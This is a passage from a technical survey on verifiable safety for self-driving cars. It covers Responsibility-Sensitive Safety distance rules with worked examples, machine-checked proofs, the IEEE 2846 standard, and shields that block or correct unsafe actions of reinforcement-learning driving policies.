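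Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each formal rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds. The car therefore only has to check whether the response would still work, without predicting what others will do.

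### The gap behind another car

Suppose the car is following the lorry in a single lane. In the worst case RSS considers, the lorry suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the gentlest rate the rule allows.

During the response time the car covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then needs the square of that speed divided by $2a_{\text{min,brake}}$ to stop. The lorry's own stopping distance counts in the car's favour, which gives

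$$d_{\min}=\Bigl[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\Bigr]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles.

For example, a car follows a lorry, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and the lorry may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. The car travels 10.25 metres before it starts braking, and by then its speed is 21 metres per second. If it brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the lorry stops in 25, so the gap must be about 40 metres. If the car must brake at 8 instead, it needs only 27.6 metres after the response time, and the required gap shrinks to about 13 metres.

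The formula compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop. Hasuo points out that this comparison is enough only because the car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the lorry's assumed maximum. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second could brake at 10 metres per second squared and reacted instantly, while the lorry ahead, at 20 metres per second, braked at no more than 5. Their stopping distances would be 45 and 40 metres, so the formula would give a minimum gap of 5 metres. But the car would need a gap of at least 10 metres to slow to the lorry's speed without hitting it, so with only 5 it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

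The situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below $d_{\min}$. The car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for the response time that follows, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The only constraint on the lorry is that it must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

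If the lorry brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 2.8 metres less. A car that had kept the 40-metre gap and responded as badly as the rule permits would hit it at about 4.7 metres per second. That car could easily avoid the crash by braking harder than the rule requires. With the 13-metre gap, the car cannot brake any harder, and the impact speed rises to 6.7 metres per second.

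The overtaking manoeuvre needs a different distance, because the car and an oncoming van are closing on each other. Both must brake, and the car must brake harder because it is on the wrong side of the road. At 20 metres per second each, with the same response time and acceleration, and braking rates of 8 metres per second squared for the car and 4 for the van, they must be at least 103 metres apart.

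### Sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users

Cars always wander slightly in their lanes, so RSS ignores sideways movement within a small margin $\mu$. For a car that drifts towards its neighbour at speed $u$, the worst-case sideways movement is

$$s(u)=\frac{u+u_\rho}{2}\,\rho+\frac{u_\rho^2}{2\,a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}},\qquad u_\rho=u+\rho\,a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}}$$

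and the safe lateral distance is $\mu+s(u_1)+s(u_2)$. With a margin of 10 centimetres, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and sideways acceleration and braking of 0.2 and 0.8 metres per second squared, two cars that run parallel need 16 centimetres between them. If one of them drifts towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 63.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if the lengthwise and sideways distances between them are both unsafe, and the distance that became unsafe last determines the response. Cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts toward the other, it must stop moving sideways. A car that comes up too fast behind another in the same lane must brake.

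RSS makes its fifth rule precise by specifying what the car must do when the other driver fails to respond. The car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that would work if that driver carried on as before, and carry it out if the car can still meet its duties to everyone else.

At junctions, the car on the main road can drive normally as long as any car on the side road can still stop before entering. A driver with a green light must brake for a car already stuck in the junction if there is room to do so. The same approach applies to pedestrians, with smaller values. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for half a second of acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and then braking at the same rate, a total movement of half a metre.

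RSS needs further assumptions about road users the car cannot see. If a building hides the main road, an unseen car could always be going fast enough to arrive too soon, so a driver who allowed for every possible speed could never pull out. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden traffic stays below a speed that depends on the place and on who has priority. The car may also assume that a child behind a parked vehicle will not run out.

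A car may likewise assume that the vehicle it follows keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead of that vehicle. Without this assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 10 metres per second squared would have to stay 45 metres behind every vehicle, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call incompatible with normal motorway driving. But suppose a lorry swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the car following the lorry has no room to do the same. The following car hits the stationary one despite having obeyed every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that responsibility is unclear in this case, because the lorry broke a rule but was not in the collision.

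### Why a compliant car does not cause a crash

The proof is by induction, illustrated here with one car following another. The rear car sets off with a safe gap, and a collision can't happen unless the gap first becomes unsafe. When it does, it equals $d_{\min}$, so the worst-case calculation applies and the proper response prevents a collision. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill, and the car may not set off again until the gap is safe. Each new stretch of driving therefore starts from a safe state, and the argument repeats.

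This is the recursive feasibility that the 2016 planner lacked. The car can always continue safely by braking, without predicting where the road leads or what traffic will look like in a minute.

When a car has many others around it, it works out its proper response to each one separately. Each response puts an upper limit on its acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. This depends on choosing duties that don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would then have had to analyse all the vehicles together and find a different proof.

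The same induction shows that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". This holds even when two road users cannot see each other, as in the case of the swerving lorry, because someone else is between them and must respond properly to both. A second induction, on the distance between road users, then shows that everyone behaves as if they could see everyone else. The result shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but it does not predict a world without accidents, which Hasuo calls unrealistic because human drivers will not always comply.

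### Machine-checked proofs

Proofs on paper can contain mistakes, especially when they cover several vehicles and phases of braking. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) therefore checked the longitudinal rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model lets the controller choose any permitted acceleration, so one proof covers every controller that follows the rules.

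The proof for two cars travelling in the same direction rests on an inequality that remains true throughout the drive:

$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}\ \le\ x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

Here $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the rear and front cars. The rear car, braking gently, would always stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked hard. Strauss and Mitsch also proved the rule for cars that drive towards each other, in a version where both brake at the same minimum rate. They then showed that neither distance can be shorter, because if the gap is at all smaller than $d_{\min}$, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

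These proofs assume that cars start at a safe distance, carry out the chosen acceleration exactly and stop before changing direction. The model leaves out tyre friction and sideways movement. Sideways movement is harder to handle because a car can reverse its sideways drift without pausing. The machine-checked part therefore covers following and head-on approach, but not cutting in, which causes much of the difficulty of motorway driving.

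Strauss and Mitsch also translated a restricted form of their models into Python, with a proof that the translation preserves safety if rounding errors are ignored. In one simulated test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. A monitor derived from the proof raised an alarm at that step. Switching to the proper response at the alarm would have prevented the collision that followed.

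Hasuo proves that a whole drive is free of collisions if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while that rule's condition held. The result requires a rule for every situation the car may meet, and deriving one takes considerable work even for a single lane. The proof of safety assumes that others behave responsibly. Hasuo treats the claim that the car itself does so separately, and this claim remains informal because nobody has defined the everyday principles of responsible driving precisely enough to prove it.

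The rules also do not ensure that a car reaches its goal. A car that has to pull over to the roadside could obey them by braking whenever a gap closes and never reach the edge of the road. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a logic, dFHL, for proving that a manoeuvre both stays safe and reaches its goal. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how this works for pulling over. The engineer splits the manoeuvre into lane changes and works backwards, so that the conditions for the first lane change guarantee that the car can make the next. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to junctions.

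### Limiting a learned policy

The simplest way to apply RSS to a learned policy is as a filter. In the arrangement Hasuo describes, the learned policy drives while an RSS condition holds with some margin. When the condition is about to fail, a switch transfers control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then returns control to the learned policy once the distance is safe. The proof concerns only the switch and the simple controller, so the network can remain a black box. But where no rule applies, the learned policy drives unprotected. Some end-to-end models now drive with filters of this kind.

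Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a design for their own car in which the policy chooses among about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as taking two seconds to settle behind a particular vehicle. A learned function can estimate each manoeuvre's long-term value, and RSS restricts the resulting commands. The researchers intend these restrictions for extreme cases and want the policy to drive in a way that rarely triggers them. Avoiding them matters for comfort as well as safety, since Hasuo warns that proper responses can be harsh.

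A designer can also use the rules in training, for instance by penalising the policy at every step where the car fails to respond properly. This has the same strengths and weaknesses as any penalty for danger that applies before a crash, so the trained policy can still break the rules in situations that were rare in training.

As a test metric, RSS scores a drive by subtracting the safe gap from the actual one, so a violation gives a negative score. This detects danger that time to collision misses. If the car follows the lorry at 5 metres and both are travelling at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, but the RSS score with the gentle braking rate is −35 metres. Hasuo mentions variants that also check whether the car responded properly when it had to.

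### What the parameters do to traffic

Someone has to choose every value in the safe distance formula except the two speeds. Hasuo quotes one set of values from Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated RSS in 2020 on recordings of people's everyday driving. The set has a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, gentle braking of 4 and hardest braking of 8. The table compares these values with the earlier examples. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour at 20 metres per second if they all kept exactly the minimum gap.

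| Parameters | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 0.5 s, gentle braking 4 | 40 m | 79 m | 1,590 |
| Calibrated values | 34 m | 70 m | 1,840 |
| Response 0.5 s, gentle braking 8 | 13 m | 19 m | 4,040 |
| Response 0.5 s, gentle braking 4, front car may stop instantly | 65 m | 135 m | 1,020 |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in traffic. Raising the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 8 metres per second squared cuts the gap by two thirds or more, while the quicker response saves only a few metres. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the calibrated values require a gap of 70 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that drivers at that speed commonly keep much less than 45.

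A gap of 70 metres encourages other drivers to move into it. If one of them cuts in 20 metres ahead, that driver is responsible under RSS, because the sideways distance became unsafe last. The car behind must still give way under the fifth rule if it can, and it then drops back until it has opened another such gap. A cautious setting can therefore produce more of the close encounters it was meant to prevent. The formula doesn't predict how many more, because that depends on how human drivers behave.

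The RSS paper responds that an automated car reacts faster and brakes better than a typical human driver, so regulators could allow it a higher guaranteed braking rate and hence a shorter gap. The drawback is that its proper response then becomes an emergency stop. If a human driver behind it cannot stop in time, that driver is at fault under the rules, but the people in the automated car still get hit. Hasuo suggests that the gap could also be shortened by letting the car swerve as well as brake when the road beside it is free.

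### Blame and harm

The RSS rules determine who is at fault, but a car can follow them and still cause serious harm. For example, if a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, an approaching car may keep its normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. RSS requires the car to brake for anyone who steps out at a safe distance. It also allows the car to slow down beforehand, as a more defensive driver might if the pedestrian looked distracted, but does not require it.

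Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that a car following RSS could help cause a crash between two others. Suppose it brakes repeatedly for no good reason. The car behind it brakes too, and eventually a third car runs into the second. Under RSS, each car accounts only for its own distance to each other road user, so the first car has broken no rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express this in a logic of obligations, in which a car that does not refrain from facilitating a crash counts as facilitating it. They conclude that RSS permits cars to facilitate accidents and needs refinement.

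The utopia result partly answers this objection, because the third car could not have hit the second if it had kept its own safe distance. The objection therefore applies only when somebody else breaks the rules, but on real roads that is most of the time. Removing the flaw would also mean giving up the separate treatment of each pair of vehicles, which keeps the duties free of contradictions and the calculation fast enough to run in a car.

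Translating the everyday rules into logic also exposed smaller problems. The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" needs a further requirement that somebody be given it, or everyone waits forever. In one natural translation, a car that slides out of control into a junction becomes obliged to make all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes, which they found too vague to formalise. This objection applies more to the wording of the rules than to the RSS paper as a whole, which formally defines both.

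Mobileye researchers proposed RSS, and Strauss and Mitsch report that the company bases its self-driving car on the model. Hasuo argues that clear rules of responsibility would remove a major obstacle for manufacturers, who now risk unforeseeable liabilities. A company that helps to define fault therefore has a commercial stake in the definition. But the Mobileye researchers argue that regulation should set the parameters, and they published their definitions for others to check, as Strauss and Mitsch did.

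### IEEE 2846

The debate over assumptions moved into a standards committee at the IEEE, the engineering association. IEEE (2020) described a draft standard that would list the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about other road users, identify ways to verify conformance and define an example model. Jack Weast chaired the group for more than two years. IEEE (2022) reported that he had stepped down when he took a new position at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a competitor, had become acting chair.

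The standard was published that year as IEEE 2846-2022. According to IEEE, the standard's binding part defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. It thus adopted RSS's premise that a car must make explicit assumptions about how others will move. A separate IEEE white paper explains how several formal safety models use these assumptions.

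A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose the values. It offers approaches to finding reasonable values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops, and validating them by examining how the safety model then behaves (IEEE, 2024). It is a recommended practice, and complying with it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for regulation that would go further and fix the values.

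IEEE lists the 2022 standard and its amendment, 2846a-2025, as active, and shows no further projects under way in the group. IEEE (2024) said the draft amendment would add assumptions for more scenarios and more types of road user.

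## Shields built from temporal-logic specifications

Under RSS, engineers must derive a proper response for each traffic situation and prove that it works. A shield automates this step. The engineer specifies what must never happen and supplies a rough model of how the world can change, and a program computes which actions to block in every state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the method to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They wanted a separate component that would interfere with the learned policy only when necessary to prevent harm.

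### The specification and the model

The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time. The operator $G$ ("always") requires a condition to hold at every step of a drive, and $X$ ("next") refers to the following step. The formula $G\,\neg\text{crash}$ forbids crashes at any time. The formula

$$G(\text{amber}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{accelerate})$$

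means that whenever the light is amber, the car must not accelerate at the next step. For automated vehicles, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest rules about keeping to the correct lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit. The policy still learns everything else, such as how to reach the destination quickly and smoothly.

The shielding method accepts only safety specifications, meaning those for which any violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because a car that has not arrived yet might still do so. The shield therefore cannot ensure that the car reaches its destination. Even a car that stays parked satisfies $G\,\neg\text{crash}$ (never crash) as long as nobody hits it.

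A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that processes the drive step by step and stores only what it needs to check the rule. For the amber rule, it must store whether the light was amber one step ago.

The second input is a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The program computed this limit without being given the exact flow rate.

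### Finding the states that are already lost

The program combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each step the environment chooses an observation that the model permits, and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if the drive ever violates the specification. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

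Suppose a car is $d$ cells from a stationary obstacle and has speed $v$. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if $d$ reaches zero or less. The program starts with all states in which $d$ is positive. On each pass, it removes the states from which every action leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed, and it stops when a pass removes nothing.

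At speed 3, the first pass removes gaps of 1 and 2 cells, because even a braking car moves 2 cells. A gap of 3 survives this pass, since the car can brake to speed 2 and stop one cell short of the obstacle. But from there it must move at least one more cell, so that state is lost too, and the second pass removes the gap of 3. In general, a car that brakes as hard as it can moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to zero. A state is therefore safe exactly when

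$$d>\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The shield allows an action if it leads to a state in the winning region. At $d=6$ and $v=2$, the car has three options:

| Action | New speed | New gap | Smallest safe gap at that speed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 5 | 1 | allows |
| Hold speed | 2 | 4 | 2 | allows |
| Accelerate | 3 | 3 | 4 | blocks |

If the car accelerated, it would still be 3 cells from the obstacle, but it would crash two steps later. The 2016 planner could miss such a danger because it checked only one second ahead.

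Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields, the first of which is correctness. A shielded system that starts in the winning region never violates the specification, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. Every winning state has at least one action that leads to another winning state, so the shield always has a safe action to offer. This is the same recursive feasibility that RSS gets from braking, but here a program finds the safe actions.

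The other property is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could then force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the policy does afterwards. However, the interference is minimal only for the given model. If the model distinguishes only between "near" and "far" obstacles, the shield has to treat every near obstacle as if it were at the shortest distance that counts as "near".

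### Before or after the learner

A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding. In post-posed shielding, the policy proposes an action and the shield replaces any unsafe action. Post-posed shielding also works for a trained policy that does not take the shield into account. With continuous controls such as steering angles, a similar correction moves the proposed action to a nearby safe one.

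If the shield replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, the replacement may differ greatly from the action the policy chose. The policy can therefore rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In a test where a robot had to avoid another moving robot on a grid, the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route, while learners that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on a worse one.

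Shielding preserves the convergence of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary decision problem. This result requires the policy to receive the shield's internal state, unless the current observation already determines it. The rule for choosing replacement actions must also stay the same throughout training.

### What reward an overruled action should get

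Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at $d=6$ and $v=2$, and the shield makes the car hold its speed instead. The training program credits the resulting reward to holding speed. It also needs a rule for what to record for accelerating, which the car didn't do.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to reward an action that the shield rejects. The first is to penalise the action, so the policy learns to avoid it without ever having crashed. Overrides are far more common than crashes, so the penalty can be small, which avoids the huge variance that a crash penalty causes. But nothing guarantees that the trained policy will never propose an unsafe action. The second is to give the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned. The policy then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and the best policy that training finds may make many of them.

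In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. It also has to stay on with preemptive shielding, because the policy never tries the blocked actions and so never learns how bad they are. A company that removed the shield to save computing time would have to show by other means that the policy was safe.

For a shield that is still learning, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a third option, which is to set the value of every rejected action to zero. Early in training, such a shield can let an unsafe action through, and the policy may earn a high reward from it. If the program then credits rejected actions with the reward of their replacements, the policy can get stuck proposing the unsafe action. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have.

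### Tests with a simulated car

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive clockwise around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel area and could turn at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The shield used only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, not the car's exact position. A desktop computer took two seconds to compute the shield.

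The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. This supports the claim that a very coarse model can be enough for a simple rule. However, there was no other traffic, so the model did not have to include other drivers' decisions.

### Moving obstacles and late observations

Other road users make the game much harder. Suppose the obstacle in the small example can move one cell towards the car at each step. Even a stationary car will eventually be hit, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. This is the boxed-in car again. The designer has to weaken the specification, for instance by counting a collision as a violation only if the car was moving, as RSS does when it concerns itself only with crashes the car causes. The safe states are then those with

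$$d>\frac{(v-1)(v+2)}{2}$$

because the obstacle gains one cell on every step until the car stops. At $d=6$ and $v=2$, the car may still hold its speed. In the worst case this leaves a gap of 3 cells, and the smallest safe gap at speed 2 is also 3.

If each observation arrives one step late, the shield can correct the reading for the car's own known movement, but the obstacle may have moved another cell since then. A corrected reading of 6 could mean a true gap of 5. Holding speed might then leave only 2 cells, so the shield has to make the car brake. A delay-resilient shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the late observation. The delay makes no difference if the obstacle cannot move.

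In this example, braking is always the safest response. But at a junction, a car may need to speed up if a crossing van is far away and brake if it is close. If a late observation leaves both possibilities open, no single action is safe in both cases. The program must then treat the situation as unsafe and keep the car from getting into it, which makes driving more cautious well before the junction.

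### Why limiting the risk of each action is not enough

A classical shield blocks any action that has a nonzero probability of leading to a violation. If the model includes tyre failures and drivers who fall asleep, such a shield would block almost every action at 20 metres per second. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing some risk.

The usual method compares each action with the safest one. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest crash probability the car can achieve from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the crash probability if it takes action $a$ and then drives as safely as possible. For a chosen number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield allows the action if

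$$\delta\,Q(s,a)\le V(s)$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every risky action and is as strict as a classical shield.

This local rule does not limit the risk of the whole drive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a three-stage example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. At each of the first two stages, the system can choose whether to take a 10% risk of failure, and at the third a 10% risk is unavoidable. Taking the first risk and then acting safely gives a total failure probability of 19%. This is less than twice the unavoidable 10%, so the shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows it. The calculation at the second stage also gives 19%, so the shield allows that risk too. A policy that takes both risks fails with a probability of 27.1%. If the designer's limit is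 20%, this policy exceeds it, although taking either risk alone would not.

The effect is larger in driving because each drive involves many decisions. If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash and the car acts ten times a second, the probability of a crash within an hour is about 3.5%.

### What a shield cannot know about the policy

Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and avoid interfering with policies that already respect it. Their proof uses five states. In driving terms, a car comes to either a bridge or a bend, with equal probability, and at each place the policy can drive safely or do something that certainly causes a crash. The limit on the crash probability is 50%. A policy that would crash at only one of the two places meets the limit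 exactly, while one that would crash at both exceeds it.

When the car reaches the bridge and the policy proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the bend. If it allows the action, the policy may be the one that crashes at both places. If it blocks the action, it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit. A classical shield avoids this problem because its limit of zero rules out the dangerous action in both places.

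Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible on those paths. It is safe, but in their experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

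A saturated shield fixes in advance where risk is allowed, for instance at the bridge but not at the bend, and permits as much as it can without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues build towards such a shield gradually, with a program that adds choices a policy has made to the allowed set one at a time and recalculates the worst total risk after each addition. The program can also do this while the system is running, but it must wait until an episode ends before using the enlarged set. They prove that updating at every step could allow unsafe policies, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

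In the larger drone-delivery model, which has about 87,000 states, a reckless policy without a shield had a 91% probability of crashing. A classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 16% of the policy's choices. With the crash probability limited to 5%, a shield built from recorded choices allowed 26% of the policy's choices, and the crash probability was exactly 5%. With a limit of 20%, the shield allowed 74% of choices, and the crash probability was 20%. Like constrained training, a permissive shield lets a reckless policy take as much risk as the limit allows.

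A local rule did much worse in a power-management model, where it allowed every choice of a policy that had a 48% probability of failure, even when the limit was as low as 1%. All these calculations assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers can estimate transition probabilities from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact can be unsafe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a range for each probability and requires the risk limit to hold for the worst values in those ranges.

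Their shield gives the drive a risk budget. Whenever the policy proposes an action $a$, it must also divide the budget by naming a budget $v(s')$ for each possible next state. No state may get less than the lowest risk that the car can be sure of achieving from there. For a single proposed action, the shield accepts the proposal if

$$\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]\ \le\ y$$

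where $y$ is the current budget and $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all the transition probabilities that the data leave plausible.

Suppose a car with a budget of 1% is about to overtake. Finishing the manoeuvre needs a budget of 0.2% if the oncoming van keeps its speed and 60% if the van speeds up. Engineers estimate a 1% chance that the van speeds up, so the average budget needed is 0.8%, and a shield that relied on this estimate would let the car pull out. If the data are also consistent with a 2% chance, the average could be 1.4%, so the robust shield blocks the manoeuvre.

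Naming the budgets in advance also avoids the problem of the bridge and the bend. A policy can take its risk at the bridge by assigning a budget of 100% to the bridge and 0% to the bend, which averages 50%. The shield then has the information it needs at both places. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the ranges, and that, under some further conditions, the shield does not exclude the best safe policy. However, learning is harder because the policy has to learn how to distribute risk as well as how to drive.

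The safety proof requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety, and the true transition probabilities must lie inside the model's ranges. The researchers set a 95% confidence level for all the ranges jointly. Data alone can never show that an event is impossible, so the designer must also know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

That last condition is hard to meet for rare crashes. By the $3/p$ rule, 20,000 samples of an action without a bad outcome show only that the probability of a bad outcome is probably below about 0.00015. Lowering that bound to $10^{-9}$ takes three billion such samples for that action in that state alone.

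In tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level when data were limited. The robust shields met it but led to lower rewards. In one Pac-Man task, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to detect rare failures.

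### Shields that learn what is dangerous

Some recent shields learn to predict danger from experience instead of using a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a network to estimate the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The shield gives the policy a cost budget. If the policy's proposed mixture of actions would exceed that budget, the shield blends in enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to stay within it. Because the budget applies to average cost, the best policy in one of the paper's examples chooses a costly action half the time, whereas a classical shield would forbid it altogether.

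They prove that the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the network's largest error for any state and action. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the largest error is 0.01, the excess can be as large as 2. For a cost of 1 per crash, with the drive ending there, this bound means nothing. An excess below $10^{-9}$ would require a largest error below $5\times10^{-12}$, even in states that the network has rarely seen. The proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

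ProSh kept its average cost below the limit most of the time in six simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5 per episode. ProSh came close to the limit, while Constrained Policy Optimization kept exceeding it but earned slightly more reward. With a limit of this size, the experiment measures control over frequent costs and provides little evidence about rare crashes.

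RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains a second policy only to avoid violations. The shield allows an action at step $t$ if the probability of a violation is below $\epsilon_t$ when this backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The probability of a violation over the whole drive is at most $\epsilon$ if the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, the shield checks the risk correctly, and the limits $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$. This avoids the accumulation of risk that occurs under the local rule.

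The per-step limits can become very small. Dividing a limit of $10^{-9}$ evenly over the 250 steps of a merge leaves $4\times10^{-12}$ per step. Goodall and Belardinelli call even division overly conservative in most cases, and also try methods that carry unused risk forward.

How RECREG checks the risk depends on what the designer knows:

- With exact transition probabilities, it can compute the risk, and the guarantee holds from the start of training.
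- With probabilities estimated from data, the guarantee holds with high confidence once training has visited every combination of state and action often enough. The sufficient number of visits grows in proportion to $(H/\epsilon')^2|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error and $|S|$ is the number of states. For 30 steps, an error of 0.001 and 1,000 states, this factor is already 900 billion.
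- Without a model, RECREG learns the risk directly, and the proof concerns the values that its estimates eventually converge to. It does not limit the number of violations before then.

In the experiments, RECREG nearly always reached the required safety probability, and most of the exceptions occurred in tasks with larger numbers of states.

### Too many states, or too few behaviours

Each additional road user multiplies the number of states. If a car has 20 possible speeds and another vehicle has 100 possible positions and 20 speeds, the game has 40,000 states. With four other vehicles, it has $3.2\times10^{14}$, before counting lanes, traffic lights or the automaton's memory. The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had 87,000 states.

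One remedy is to compute a separate shield for each road user and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. But such an action is not guaranteed to exist, whereas RSS uses only duties that do not conflict. Heck and colleagues also point to earlier work on online shielding, which calculates risks during operation for a limited number of steps ahead. This saves computation but can miss dangers beyond that limit.

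A small model is easier to solve but more likely to leave out something that can happen on the road. The proof in the first example covers only stationary obstacles. Its shield would let a car at speed 1 hold its speed with 2 cells to go. If the obstacle is a trailer that rolls one cell towards the car, the gap falls to zero and the car hits it.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so it counts as having won the game once the environment does something the model excludes. Every action from then on leads to a state that counts as won, so a shield built exactly to their definition would no longer block any action. The designer can avoid this by treating the mismatch as an alarm that triggers a fallback manoeuvre. Adding the missing behaviour to the model is better still, although each addition gives the environment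 more ways to win, and the shield then has to block more of the policy's chosen actions.

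## Safety layers and barrier functions that correct the policy's actions

A shield can check actions one by one when there are only a few, but a steering angle or an acceleration can take any value within a range. For such controls, a safety layer computes the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies a constraint. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a layer that learns its constraint from data. Control barrier functions, which come from control theory, derive the constraint from equations of motion instead.

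### The nearest action under a learned constraint

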